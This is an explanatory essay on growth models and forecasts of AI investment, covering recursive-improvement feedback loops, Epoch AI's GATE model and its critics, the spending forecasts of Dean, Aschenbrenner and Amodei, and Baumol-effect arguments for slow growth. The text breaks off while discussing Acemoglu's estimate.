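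Suppose machines do the research while production still depends on people. The number of AI researchers then grows in proportion to output, and growth accelerates only if λ/β is above 1. If λ/β is a third, growth does not accelerate. With a population growing by 1% a year, automating research would then raise the long-run growth of technology from 0.33% to 0.5% a year, after a temporary burst of faster growth as capital moves into research.

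Economic feedback makes the test easier to pass. Better technology raises output, more output pays for more capital, and more capital supports both production and research. If α is the weight of capital in production and ξ its weight in research, growth accelerates when

ξ ÷ (1 − α) > β.

When machines do all the research, ξ equals λ. With α at a third, the requirement falls from λ/β above 1 to λ/β above two thirds. Correcting for the fall in researchers' average ability as their numbers grow raises the whole-economy estimate to about three fifths, which is still too low. Estimates for narrower fields are higher, at more than 1 for software and about 5 for semiconductors. Once machines can also do all the work of production, α is effectively 1, and growth accelerates whatever the values of λ and β. Trammell and Korinek therefore find the automation of production a more reliable source of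 fast growth than the automation of research.

Scarce land and minerals would weaken this result less than one might expect. Natural resources earn less than 5% of world income. If their share stayed at 5%, machines did all other work, and technology improved by 1% a year, output would grow by 20% a year instead of 1.5%. AI spending would grow at the same rate if it remained a constant share of output. That is far faster than Cotra assumed, but much slower than the 69% increase in the five large builders' capex in 2025. Economic growth could therefore keep raising the limit even if growth in AI spending slowed a great deal.

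### A network of research sectors

The model of Davidson and colleagues has three research sectors, while older models usually have one. The three sectors improve software, computer hardware and everything else, and a fourth sector produces goods. Each sector uses human labor and AI. The supply of AI labor depends on the quality of software, the quality of chips and the number of chips the economy has bought.

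Progress in one research sector helps the others. Better chips let software researchers run more experiments, and better software helps engineers design chips. Google DeepMind's AlphaChip, an AI method for arranging the components of a chip, has reportedly helped design every generation of Google's AI chips since 2020. Because of these technological feedback loops, a sector that would slow down on its own as new ideas get harder to find can keep accelerating if a neighboring sector helps it enough.

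In the economic feedback loop, part of the extra output goes into chips, which supply AI labor to all four sectors. The economic and technological loops strengthen each other because each dollar of investment buys more AI labor as chips improve.

Today's economy is far from such acceleration. In a simple version with one research sector, the January draft gives capital a weight of 0.4 in production and 0.1 in research, and sets β at 3.4. Under the condition above, capital's weight in research would have to be about 2, twenty times the draft's value. Automation changes this by replacing labor with chips, because extra output can increase the supply of chips but not of labor.

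In the full model, output grows superexponentially when

f_Y + f_S/β_S + f_H/β_H + f_A/(ℓ × β_A) > 1.

Each f is the fraction of tasks that AI performs in one sector: goods production (Y), software research (S), hardware research (H) or general research (A). Each β measures how quickly ideas in a sector get harder to find, and ℓ is labor's share of income. A sector with a low β has more influence because additional AI researchers there keep producing results for longer.

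The table evaluates the condition using the draft's values of about 1 for β_S, 0.2 for β_H and 3.1 for β_A. It uses a labor share of 0.6, in line with the draft's capital share of 0.4. The last two columns show how much each sector contributes to the sum.

| Sector | Weight of full automation | AI does 13.3% of tasks everywhere | AI does all software research and 5% of tasks elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
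| Goods production | 1 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| Software research | 1 | 0.13 | 1.00 |
| Hardware research | 5 | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| General research | 0.54 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| **Sum** | **7.54** | **1.00** | **1.33** |

*Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column about the paper, reports the threshold of about 13%. Two thirds of the sum at that threshold comes from hardware research, where the difficulty of finding new ideas has risen much more slowly than elsewhere. According to the column, automating a task in hardware research has about ten times the effect of automating one in goods production, while the draft's simplified condition gives a factor of five. On either figure, hardware research matters far more than its small share of the economy suggests.

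Growth also rises quickly as the economy nears the threshold. According to the column, automating 8% of tasks would double long-run growth. A feedback loop that returns a fraction x of every boost multiplies the original boost by 1 + x + x² + …, which equals 1/(1 − x). The multiplier is 2 when x is 0.5 and 10 when x is 0.9. AI could therefore have modest effects on an economy for some time and then much larger ones after a little more automation.

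### The six-year simulation

The paper's most striking result comes from a simulation in which AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks in every other sector. Within six years, the equations reach a singularity, the point at which they give infinite output. Davidson and colleagues calibrated the simulation to trends in AI progress. The column cites estimates that the world's stock of AI compute has doubled every seven months since 2022, and that better algorithms have cut the compute needed for a given result by about two thirds a year since 2012.

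The fast starting point explains how a singularity could be so near. For the hyperbolic growth rule dY/dt ∝ Y^c,

years to infinity = 1 ÷ [(c − 1) × starting growth rate].

This equation is far simpler than the model, but it shows that the date depends on the starting growth rate and on c. A two-thirds yearly cut in the compute required means that algorithmic efficiency triples every year, a continuous growth rate of about 110%. If efficiency starts at that rate and c is 1.15, it reaches infinity in about six years. An economy that starts at 3% growth with the same c takes about 220 years. If c is only 1.01, even algorithmic efficiency takes about 90 years. According to the column, output in the full model may also take many decades to diverge when the loops are only just strong enough.

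The result also depends heavily on β_S, which measures how much harder software ideas become to find. At the draft's value of 1, fully automated software research alone contributes 1.00 to the sum, which is exactly the threshold. Automating 5% of tasks elsewhere adds the other 0.33, mostly through hardware research. If β_S were above about 1.5, the sum would be below 1 and growth would not explode. The draft describes β_S as harder to estimate than its hardware counterpart and as an important subject for future research.

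The model also assumes that plentiful AI work can make up for scarce human work, though at a declining rate, and this assumption matters at least as much. When AI does 5% of the tasks in a sector, a millionfold increase in AI labor about doubles that sector's output, even if people do no more of the other 95%. Output can therefore grow without limit if AI labor does. If the human tasks were bottlenecks, extra AI labor would eventually add almost nothing. The thresholds, which the draft itself calls strikingly low, are so low because the model rules out such bottlenecks.

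Davidson and colleagues also examined the effect of bottlenecks. As AI workers become abundant, each further 1% of them adds a smaller percentage to output, and growth gradually slows. Explosive growth remains possible if AI takes over new tasks fast enough to offset this effect. The six-year simulation leaves bottlenecks out, so it is best read as an illustration of how strong the loops could be under favorable conditions. Whether anything like it happened would depend on how fast AI took over new tasks.

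### Which loops need more spending

In an earlier research note, *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) tried to put probabilities on the loops. They worked at Forethought, a research organization that studies the effects of advanced AI. For each loop they estimated r, the number of times output doubles when all the research done so far doubles. If r is above 1, progress accelerates. In the notation of the growth model, r is roughly 1/β.

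For software, estimates of r from different fields range from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems, with image recognition at 1.4. An estimate that also allows for gains in ability is 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. For chip technology, the estimate starts at about 5, falls to 3 when only human thinking is counted, and then doubles because better chips also allow the training of more capable AI. It is then lowered because ideas are getting harder to find and current chip designs are approaching physical limits, but r is still expected to be comfortably above 1.

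Chip production relies on robots that can build factories. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, which gives an r of 1 before any improvement in the robots. Even slight improvements would push r above 1, unless raw materials became much harder to extract.

| Loop | What AI does | Does it need more spending? | Chance of acceleration from this loop alone | Chance together with the loops above it |
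|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Finds better algorithms, data and training methods | No | About 50% | – |
| Chip technology | Designs better chips | Not necessarily: the same budget buys more compute | About 65% | About 75% |
| Chip production | Builds more chips and factories, using robots | Yes | About 80% | About 90% |

If the loops were independent, chances of 50%, 65% and 80% would give a probability of more than 96% that at least one was strong enough. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill gave a lower figure because the same discovery could weaken several loops at once. For example, if extra intelligence turned out to help little with research, all three would be weaker.

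The percentages apply only after AI has taken over the work of improving AI, and they leave out regulation and other human obstacles. They also cover only whether progress would accelerate, not by how much. Under those conditions, the case for acceleration seems strongest for chip production, the loop that needs the most money and factories. Someone who doubts the software loop can still expect AI progress to accelerate, but only if economic growth or investment continues to fund more chips.

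### Adding the loops together

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) combines the software and economic loops in one condition for AI progress to become self-sustaining, meaning that it keeps accelerating even if outside inputs such as human labor stop growing. Halperin and Trammell are among its authors, and its mathematics comes from Davidson and colleagues' model, so the paper states the argument more clearly but isn't independent support for it.

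The condition uses these quantities:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| A | Algorithmic efficiency: how little training compute a given level of capability requires |
| Ȧ | The rate at which researchers and AI improve A |
| C | AI capability |
| Y | Output, or a company's revenue |
| T | Compute for training AI |
| D | Data for training AI |
| E | Compute for research experiments |
| K | Compute for running AI systems that do research |
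| ε(X,Z) | Elasticity: the percentage change in X caused by a 1% change in Z, other inputs staying the same |

Progress in algorithms sustains its own acceleration when three terms add up to more than 1:

**Core loop:** ε(Ȧ,C) × ε(C,A) ÷ [1 − ε(Ȧ,A)]

**Output pays for training:** ε(Y,C) × [ε(C,T) + ε(C,D)]

**Output pays for research:** ε(C,A) × ε(Y,C) × [ε(Ȧ,E) + ε(Ȧ,K)] ÷ [1 − ε(Ȧ,A)]

The main loop is the software feedback loop, which has two parts. First, more capable AI raises economic output, which pays for more training compute and data, which make AI more capable again even if algorithms don't improve. Second, the extra output pays for AI researchers and experiments, which improve the algorithms.

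The self-feedback term ε(Ȧ,A) measures how past progress affects the search for new ideas. The lower it is, the harder ideas become to find. The condition assumes that this term and the training term are both below 1, because otherwise either could produce acceleration by itself.

An example with invented values shows how the economy can determine the outcome. Suppose the core loop is 0.6, and capability rises by 1% with either a 1% improvement in algorithms or a 1% increase in training compute. A 1% increase in both kinds of research compute speeds up algorithmic progress by 0.5%, and the self-feedback and data terms are zero. The only value left to set is ε(Y,C), the effect of capability on output.

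| Contribution | ε(Y,C) = 0.1 | ε(Y,C) = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Core loop | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Output pays for training | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Output pays for research | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| **Sum** | **0.75** | **1.05** |

When ε(Y,C) is 0.1, AI continues to improve, but its percentage growth rate falls unless something from outside, such as more human researchers, keeps it up. When ε(Y,C) is 0.3, the growth rate rises without outside help. The threshold is about 0.27. The software loop is the same in both cases, so a loop that is too weak to accelerate AI progress on its own can do so if AI has a large enough effect on output. With no core loop, the threshold would be about 0.67. With a core loop above 1, AI progress would accelerate even if it had no effect on the economy.

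When ideas get harder to find, the core loop and the research term weaken, but the training term stays the same. If the self-feedback term were −1 instead of zero, the sum in the right-hand column would fall from 1.05 to 0.675. The elasticities can also change as AI develops, so a sum above 1 today may produce only a spurt of growth. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that the core loop is currently too weak to sustain acceleration, though it seems to be getting stronger.

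### A country's output or one company's revenue

Y can stand for GDP or for the revenue of one AI company. If Y is revenue, the loop is already easy to see. A better model attracts customers, and their payments help buy chips for the next model. The loop can work even if AI barely changes GDP, because a company can win customers from its rivals and people can spend money on AI that they used to spend on something else.

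Growth in an AI company's revenue can raise its spending up to the limit, but only GDP growth can raise the limit itself. Suppose that a 1% rise in capability increases the company's revenue by 0.3% but GDP by only 0.1%. With the other values from the example, the company's loop adds up to 1.05, so its progress accelerates. But its revenue is growing faster than the economy, so its share of output is rising. When that share can rise no further, its revenue can grow only as fast as GDP. The elasticity then falls to 0.1, the sum falls to 0.75, and the acceleration ends.

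A single company can also buy more chips without raising their price much, but an industry that buys a large part of the world's chips cannot, as the rising price of memory shows. Cunningham and colleagues expect the wider economic loops to be slower than the software loop, and they list running out of GDP among the reasons acceleration might fail.

The condition assumes that investment in compute and data grows in proportion to output, so a 1% increase in output brings a 1% increase in the training compute, research compute and data added each year. In the spending equation, this means that AI's share of output and the amount of compute and data each dollar buys are both constant. The condition therefore fits the period after AI's share has stopped rising, when spending on AI can increase only through economic growth.

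The assumption can be wrong in either direction. If investors keep raising AI's share of output, compute grows faster than output and the economic terms are larger than the condition implies. If chips become scarce and a 1% increase in output buys only 0.5% more compute, the training and research terms are halved. In the example with ε(Y,C) at 0.3, the sum drops from 1.05 to 0.825, and progress no longer sustains itself. Falling chip prices would have the opposite effect. The condition also leaves out the delay between earning the money and switching on the data center, which affects how fast progress can accelerate even when the sum is above 1.

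### What a singularity means for spending

A singularity in one of these models means that, under the assumptions used, the loops more than make up for the growing difficulty of finding ideas. The infinite value is not a forecast of output or of AI spending. Trammell and Korinek expect that growth could not continue forever with fixed resources and fixed technology, but they think the limits are distant. People use less than one five-thousandth of the energy that sunlight delivers to the Earth's surface. Growth could therefore accelerate for a long time before the limits mattered. The forecast GATE, which models the same loops in more detail, is designed to trace such a period year by year.

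The date of a singularity is also a poor guide to how much money would be available before it. Two economies could both follow hyperbolic paths that reach infinity after six years, with one initially growing by 3% a year and the other by 30%. After five years, output would be 38% above its original level in the first economy and 25 times its original level in the second. If both began with AI spending of $755 billion a year and kept its share of output constant, they would then be spending about $1 trillion and $19 trillion a year, respectively.

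## Forecasts in which growth pays for more AI

Forecasting how much money will go into AI in a given year requires rules for who invests, what return they expect and how much compute their money buys, which a condition for accelerating growth does not provide. The most detailed such forecast is Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, which builds the economic feedback loop into a simulation of the world economy. Other forecasts leave out most of the economy and cover only investors, chip suppliers or a single company. Their spending figures are far smaller than GATE's and have so far been much closer to actual spending.

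### How GATE turns money into automated work

*GATE*, a technical paper by Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues (2025), describes their model of the same name, which has three modules. The compute module converts spending on chips, chip research and algorithm research into effective compute. Better algorithms make every chip already in use more effective, while better chip designs only help chips bought afterwards. About 30% of chips wear out or become obsolete each year.

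Research in GATE follows the same kind of rule as in the growth models, but its input is money instead of researchers. By default, λ, the effect of extra research, is 0.14 for both hardware and software. The growth models' β, which GATE calls φ, is 0.077 for hardware and 0.32 for software. With these values, to keep progress at the same pace, the research budget has to grow by 46% each time hardware efficiency doubles and almost fivefold each time software efficiency doubles. A fast software feedback loop is therefore impossible in GATE unless the whole economy also grows extraordinarily fast.

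The automation module links effective compute to the share of tasks AI can do. That share starts at 10% and begins to rise when the compute used to train the largest model passes about 10^30.5 operations. It reaches 100% at 10^36.5, a figure taken from Cotra's work. Between those points, each tenfold increase in compute automates about another 15% of tasks. Running a model for longer on each task can make up for a training run that is up to 300 times too small.

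The simulation divides compute between training AI and running "digital workers". The hardest tasks take a billion times as much compute per worker as the easiest. At the start of the simulation, all the compute for running AI could run only about 10,000 workers on the hardest tasks, so automating a task has little effect until compute becomes much more plentiful.

The economy module combines the work of people and AI with buildings and machines. Tasks complement each other, so a surplus of automated work cannot fully replace scarce human work. Suppose that AI labor on automated tasks becomes unlimited, people move freely to the remaining tasks, and the stock of other capital does not change. GATE's default values then imply

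highest possible output = (1 − f)^(−1.65) × output without AI,

where f is the share of tasks automated. Output can be at most 1.8 times its original level when AI does 30% of tasks, 3.1 times at 50% and 45 times at 90%. At 100% this limit disappears, because chips can then supply every kind of labor.

The formula also shows how partial automation can produce very fast growth. Automating 30% of tasks instead of 10% raises the highest possible output by about 51%. The economy would grow by 23% a year if it realized that gain in two years, but by only about 4% a year if it took ten. In GATE, AI takes over a task as soon as it can do it and the compute is worth the cost, but real businesses take years to reorganize their work around a new technology, which would spread the same gain over a longer period.

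### How the model chooses investment

GATE has no cap on AI's share of output. A "social planner", an imagined decision-maker for the whole world, divides each year's output among consumption, chips, hardware research, software research and other capital. The planner also divides compute between training and running AI. These choices are made to maximize a typical household's well-being from consumption over time, discounting the future by 5% a year.

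Willingness to give up consumption limits spending in GATE. The model assumes that an extra dollar matters less to richer people, and by default a household that has become twice as rich values it 63% less. The planner is therefore reluctant to make people poorer today to benefit descendants who will be much richer anyway. A planner who was more patient, or who discounted gains to richer people less, would invest more. The planner also knows from the start how much compute full automation requires, so fear of a wasted investment does not reduce spending.

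A second restraint is the cost of expanding the supply of chips quickly. If x is the amount of compute added in a year as a share of the existing stock, the default settings multiply its normal price by

[(1 + 2x)^4 − 1] ÷ 8x.

The multiple is 2.3 when the year's additions are 30% of the existing stock of chips, just enough to replace those that wear out. It rises to 10 when additions equal the existing stock, and to 39 when they are twice the stock. Ten times as much spending would raise the year's additions from 100% of the stock to only about 216%.

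Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues chose the exponent of 4 because chip production depends on specialized equipment and materials, and new factories take about two years to build. They had little data for estimating the exponent. With an exponent of 2, adding compute equal to the whole stock would cost twice the normal price instead of ten times. Each dollar would buy much more compute, but total spending might not rise, because the planner could also reach full automation with less money.

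The model's physical limits are much further away. Hardware efficiency can rise to at most 100,000 times its starting level, and the maximum for software is at least 10,000 times its starting level. Progress in each slows as it approaches its maximum. Waste heat eventually limits usable compute to about 2 × 10^38 operations a year, some 20 billion times the compute available for running AI at the start. These limits can affect growth late in a simulation, but they have little effect on spending in the 2020s.

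### Why $25 trillion could look like a good investment

*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) estimates that, under its model's default settings, the optimal world investment in AI in 2025 was $25 trillion, or 24% of world output. The world saves about 27% of its output, so AI would have used nearly all of those savings unless people consumed less. The simulated economy grows by 23% in 2027. Growth passes 20% a year when AI can do 30% of tasks, and reaches 30%, the usual threshold for explosive growth, when AI can do 50% to 70% of them.

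Potlogea and Ho explain the enormous investment by the amount of income at stake. Workers around the world earn roughly $50 trillion a year, and under full automation much of that would go to AI. At a discount rate of 5%, an income of $50 trillion a year forever is worth $1,000 trillion when it begins. If it begins in ten years, it is worth about $614 trillion today, and if it begins in nine, about $645 trillion. An investor who could capture all of this income would therefore gain $31 trillion from bringing full automation forward by one year, so it would be worth spending an extra $25 trillion to do so.

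This calculation is more convincing for an investor than for the world as a whole. Wages that pass from workers to the owners of AI are income for the owners but not new output. The world gains only if AI produces more than the workers did, which happens in GATE because digital workers eventually far outnumber people. Even the owners may keep little of the gain if competition between them drives down the price of AI labor.

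Three optional additions to the model make investment less attractive or automation less productive:

| Addition | What changes | Setting used by Potlogea and Ho |
|---|---|---|
| Research benefits that go to others | The planner undervalues spending on hardware and software research | Research counts for a tenth of its true value |
| Uncertainty | The planner does not know how much AI can automate | 50% chance that automation stops at 30% of tasks |
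| No job changes | People whose tasks AI takes over do not move to other work | Nobody moves |

The first addition alone hardly changes investment in 2025, perhaps because it affects research rather than chip purchases. Together with uncertainty, it reduces investment from 24% of world output to about 15%. With all three additions, growth is still 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks, and it becomes explosive at around full automation. The finding that large-scale automation speeds up growth is therefore fairly robust to these frictions, at least within the model. But the predicted investment is still far too high, since 15% of world output is about $16 trillion and the five largest American builders spent $381 billion in 2025.

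### The gap between the model and real investors

Potlogea and Ho consider growth of 23% in 2027 extremely unlikely, and Epoch AI does not present GATE's outputs as its own forecasts. Potlogea and Ho admit they cannot fully explain why actual investment is so low. Companies may expect to keep only a small part of AI's benefits, or fear regulation and special taxes. Investors may be unsure what it costs to automate physical work, or may follow convention. Potlogea and Ho still take GATE's result as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, leaving aside any harm that AI development might do.

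That evidence is weak. The model's best investment is about 65 times what the main builders spent, which may mean that investors are too cautious, but may equally mean that the model leaves out something they can see. The forecast for 2027 is also hard to test separately, because nobody invested $25 trillion in 2025. Ordinary growth in 2027 would not show how the economy would have responded to such a sum.

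The economist Ben Golub called GATE an impressive achievement in his review for Epoch AI and recommended that a journal publish it. His main concern was that GATE holds constant how well AI can substitute for people. AI might begin by doing routine work that makes experts more productive, then learn to do the experts' own work or supervise them, and the effect of further automation on output would change as this happened. He also found the assumptions about adjustment costs debatable and wanted the model to include taxes and subsidies.

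Golub doubted that private companies necessarily invest too little in AI research. They may underinvest because they do not receive all the benefits of their discoveries, but they may also overinvest because they do not bear all the risks of dangerous AI, or because they hope to gain a monopoly in a winner-take-all market. GATE's option to undervalue research accounts only for the benefits that companies do not receive.

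The economists Benzell and Fradkin (2025) criticized GATE more sharply in a podcast episode, *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*. They put the chance of world growth above 20% in 2027 at about one in a thousand. When Benzell chose the most pessimistic settings the online version allowed, growth still reached 10% in 2030. He objected that a useful model should allow for growth not taking off at all. If no permitted setting produces slow growth, finding fast growth under many settings is weaker evidence for fast growth than it seems.

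GATE's lack of robots is a large omission. Epoch AI acknowledges that the model lets software replace people in every task, even tasks that would require a robot body. Benzell and Fradkin argued that full automation would mean replacing much of the world's existing equipment, which could take a long time. They also pointed out that several laboratories train similar models separately, while GATE's planner trains each model once. Benzell suggested dividing training compute by five to correct for this. Since a tenfold increase in compute automates about 15% of tasks, the correction would lower the automated share by about ten percentage points in the middle of the transition.

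Benzell also objected to having a typical household decide how much the world saves in GATE. If AI moves income from workers to the owners of capital, saving will depend on how the owners behave, and governments can change the amount saved by running deficits or funding a crash program. He would have preferred to let users set the saving rate. Investment would then be an assumption of the model rather than a result, but users could more easily see how growth depends on how much people are willing to invest.

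Other omissions make GATE's growth forecasts too low. In the model, AI improves chips and algorithms and does people's work, but it does not invent better medicines, materials or factory methods. Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues left out this wider research partly because it can produce hyperbolic growth, which their method for finding the best investment cannot easily handle. GATE therefore lacks one of the feedback loops in the growth model of Davidson, Halperin and colleagues.

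GATE also cannot show whether spending on AI development could grow without end, though it does estimate how much might be worth spending to reach full automation. Once the largest training run reaches 10^36.5 operations, AI can do every task with the least computation possible for a given level of software. Further training would bring no benefit, so the planner has no reason to spend on it. Spending on chips to run AI can continue to grow. Research on efficiency can also grow until efficiency reaches its maximum.

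### Investors who wait for evidence

GATE's planner knows what AI will eventually do, so it invests before AI has earned much. In an earlier model by Tom Davidson, which also supplied GATE's method of linking compute to automation, investors react to events. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (Davidson 2023) examines how quickly AI would improve as it approached and passed human level. The slides *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* include an economic feedback loop in which investors respond to AI's economic impact.

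In Davidson's model, investment speeds up once AI has automated about 6% of cognitive work, because investors then "wake up" to its potential. Before that point, the pace of their reaction limits spending. If they reacted sooner, spending and the compute available for further automation would rise sooner. Davidson estimated that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them.

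Investors have clearly woken up, whether or not AI had reached 6% by then. They raised spending quickly after AI products began to sell but never came close to spending a tenth of world output, so they look more like Davidson's investors than GATE's planner.

### Forecasts limited by chips or revenue

*AI 2027*, a scenario about the rapid arrival of superhuman AI, includes *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), in which chip supply limits how fast AI compute grows. Dean expected production of AI chips to grow by a factor of 1.65 a year, limited by advanced packaging, which connects processors to memory, and by the production of high-bandwidth memory. Chips would also become about 1.35 times as efficient every year, so the world's stock of AI compute would grow about 2.25-fold a year and reach ten times its early 2025 level by the end of 2027.

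Dean expected factories to double their raw packaging and memory capacity each year, but forecast slower growth in chip production because newer chips are harder to make. Without that adjustment, production after three years would be about 78% higher. The supply of silicon wafers would have allowed this faster growth over those three years. AI chips used at most about 3% of the leading manufacturer's most advanced wafer capacity in 2023, and doubling every year would have raised that share to only about 40% by 2027. After that, Dean expected wafer supply to slow production growth to about 1.25-fold a year.

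World output has little effect on AI spending in this forecast. Dean projected worldwide spending on AI data centers of $400 billion in 2025, $600 billion in 2026 and $1 trillion in 2027, which is less than 1% of world output. The money comes from customers. The leading AI company's yearly revenue rises from $14 billion to $45 billion and then $140 billion over those years, while its compute bill rises from $16 billion to $40 billion and then $100 billion. Its revenue covers its compute bill from 2026 onward, before counting staff and other costs.

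Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a bolder forecast in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected total AI investment of about $500 billion in 2026 and more than $1 trillion a year by 2027, with a single training cluster costing over $1 trillion by 2030. He expected rapidly growing revenue to persuade companies to pay for it, and electricity to be the tightest limit on supply. Nesov later estimated that a leading training system in 2030 would cost $770 billion, not far below Aschenbrenner's figure for a single cluster. They disagree mainly about whether AI will earn enough by then to pay for it.

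Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expects the AI industry's spending to reach multiple trillions of dollars a year by 2028 or 2029. He explained his reasoning in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. In a clip titled *The AI Industry Will Hit Trillions by 2030*, he says he finds it hard to imagine that AI revenue will not reach trillions of dollars before 2030. He describes a plausible path on which AI becomes a "country of geniuses" in a data center in 2028, and revenue then climbs from the low hundreds of billions into the trillions.

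Amodei nevertheless refuses to spend as if this were certain. Asked why Anthropic had not ordered $10 trillion of compute for mid-2027, he said that the world could not produce that much and that if the geniuses arrived a year late, "you go bankrupt", according to The Decoder. He had already said in December 2025 that data centers can take years to set up, while nobody knows how quickly AI's economic value will grow, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Says Some Tech Firms Too Risky With AI Spending* (2025). Fortune (2026) reports that he thinks even a slight miscalculation could ruin the company.

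A company can forecast the size of its market correctly and still fail because growth starts a year late. Suppose a company earns $50 billion a year and expects its revenue to triple every year. It orders $400 billion of compute for delivery in two years, when it expects to earn $450 billion. If growth starts a year late, it will owe $400 billion with revenue of only $150 billion. Investors willing to cover the shortfall would loosen this limit on spending, and the supply of compute would then become the main limit.

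| Forecast | Main limit on spending | If the limit were looser | AI spending forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| GATE | Willingness to give up consumption, and the cost of expanding chip supply fast | A more patient planner invests more; easier expansion buys more compute per dollar | $25 trillion in 2025 |
| Davidson | How soon investors see AI's potential | Spending and automation accelerate earlier | Depends on the scenario |
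| Dean | Chip packaging and memory | Production grows faster until wafers run short | $600 billion in 2026, $1 trillion in 2027 |
| Aschenbrenner | AI revenue and electricity | Larger clusters sooner | $500 billion in 2026, over $1 trillion in 2027 |
| Amodei | The risk that revenue arrives late | Companies order more, up to what suppliers can produce | Multiple trillions a year by 2028 or 2029 |

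### How the forecasts compare with 2026

AI spending in 2026 has been close to what Dean and Aschenbrenner expected. Subtracting the five largest builders' 2022 capital spending from those companies' October forecasts, as before, leaves roughly $620–640 billion for AI, not counting smaller or Chinese builders. Dean's figure for 2025 was too high. The same method gives about $265 billion for that year, even including specialist data center companies.

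The dollar figures match, but the money may have bought less computing power than Dean expected. He assumed that a given amount of computing power would cost 20% less in 2026 than in 2025, but memory prices rose.

Revenue has grown faster than the companies predicted. In August 2025 Anthropic told investors that its revenue might be as much as $26 billion in 2026 and $70 billion in 2028, according to Fortune. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Fortune, November 2026) gives revenue of $17 billion for that quarter, a yearly rate of $68 billion, which is almost the level projected for 2028. The quarterly growth rates in the article imply about $33 billion for the first nine months, so the full-year total should exceed the $45 billion that Dean expected for the leading company.

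This is good evidence for a feedback loop between a company's revenue and its spending, but much weaker evidence that economic growth is paying for AI. Despite Amodei's caution, Anthropic had committed about $895 billion to future purchases by November, mostly of computing and infrastructure. But recent US growth, though strong, has been far below the growth in GATE, and the new revenue still comes mostly from AI's rising share of what people and businesses spend.

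Amodei's forecast does not need faster economic growth either. AI spending would rise from about $630 billion in 2026 to $2 trillion in 2028 if it grew by 78% a year, or in 2029 if it grew by 47%. If world output rose by 5% a year in nominal terms, $2 trillion would be only about 1.4% of it in 2029. Spending could then grow by 47% a year for another seven years before reaching 15% of world output, the share that GATE gives after allowing for uncertainty and undervalued research. On that path, AI spending would not depend on faster economic growth until the mid-2030s, unless investors or suppliers set a lower limit first.

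## The view that growth will be too slow to raise the limit much

Some economists expect AI to transform the economy but add little to growth for decades. One of them, Charles Jones of Stanford University, argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that growth will speed up only after machines have taken over the vast majority of tasks. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) points out that he reaches this conclusion while accepting that AI's capabilities will keep growing very rapidly. If he is right, the economy will be only a little larger than normal growth would have made it when AI spending nears its limit.

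### Baumol effects

The argument rests on Baumol effects, named after the economist William Baumol, who described them in the 1960s. When one kind of work gets much cheaper but people still need other kinds, spending and effort shift to those other kinds. If a hospital's paperwork became free, for example, the hospital would still need nurses. Nearly all of its budget would then go to nursing, and any further progress would depend on how fast nursing improved.

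A computer chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. Yet *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) shows that computers' share of income in American private business fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% in recent years, because prices fell faster than the quantity of computing grew.

The size of the effect depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which measures how readily people replace one task with another when relative prices change. If the elasticity is below 1, a task that gets cheaper takes a smaller share of spending. If it is above 1, the cheaper task takes a larger share, and an unlimited supply of it is enough to make output unlimited.

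### What automating half of all tasks would add

Suppose that output combines many equally weighted tasks:

output = (average of x^ρ over all tasks)^(1/ρ),

where x is the amount of work that goes into a task and ρ is the substitution parameter. The elasticity is 1/(1 − ρ), so a ρ of −0.65 gives an elasticity of 0.61. At the start x is 1 for every task, and output is also 1.

AI then makes half of the tasks unlimited and free. Because ρ is negative, x^ρ falls to zero for those tasks, and the average falls to 0.5. If the people who did the automated tasks contribute nothing more, output rises to 0.5^(1/−0.65), about 2.9 times its original level. If they all move to the remaining tasks, each of those gets twice as much labor, and output is twice as high, at about 5.8 times its original level.

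By the same formula, if AI increases the output of half the tasks tenfold and the output of the other half stays the same, the automated half's share of spending falls from 50% to 18%. After a hundredfold increase, it falls to 5%.

The table repeats the calculation for other shares of tasks and for an elasticity of 0.3, the value that Jones and Tonetti use. Each entry is output as a multiple of its original level.

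| Share of tasks that AI makes free | Elasticity 0.61, workers stay put | Elasticity 0.61, workers move | Elasticity 0.3, workers stay put | Elasticity 0.3, workers move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.9 | 5.8 | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| 75% | 8.4 | 34 | 1.8 | 7.2 |
| 90% | 35 | 350 | 2.7 | 27 |
| 95% | 100 | 2,000 | 3.6 | 72 |
| 99% | 1,200 | 120,000 | 7.2 | 720 |

All of these gains are finite. Output can grow without limit only if the automated share approaches 100%, or if people keep getting better at the tasks they still do. The example leaves out the buildings, equipment and other capital that an economy would add as it became richer.

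### Estimates that hold AI's abilities fixed

The best-known low forecast comes from Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, applies a version of Hulten's theorem, a standard result for adding up small improvements across an economy:

productivity gain = share of tasks that AI affects × average cost saving on those tasks.

Acemoglu expects AI to add about 0.06 percentage points a year to the growth of total factor productivity, according to *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critique of his working paper. Total factor productivity is the output an economy gets from given amounts of labor and capital. The added growth comes to about 0.6% over a decade, which is about what the economy would gain if AI affected 4.5% of tasks by value and cut their cost by 14%.

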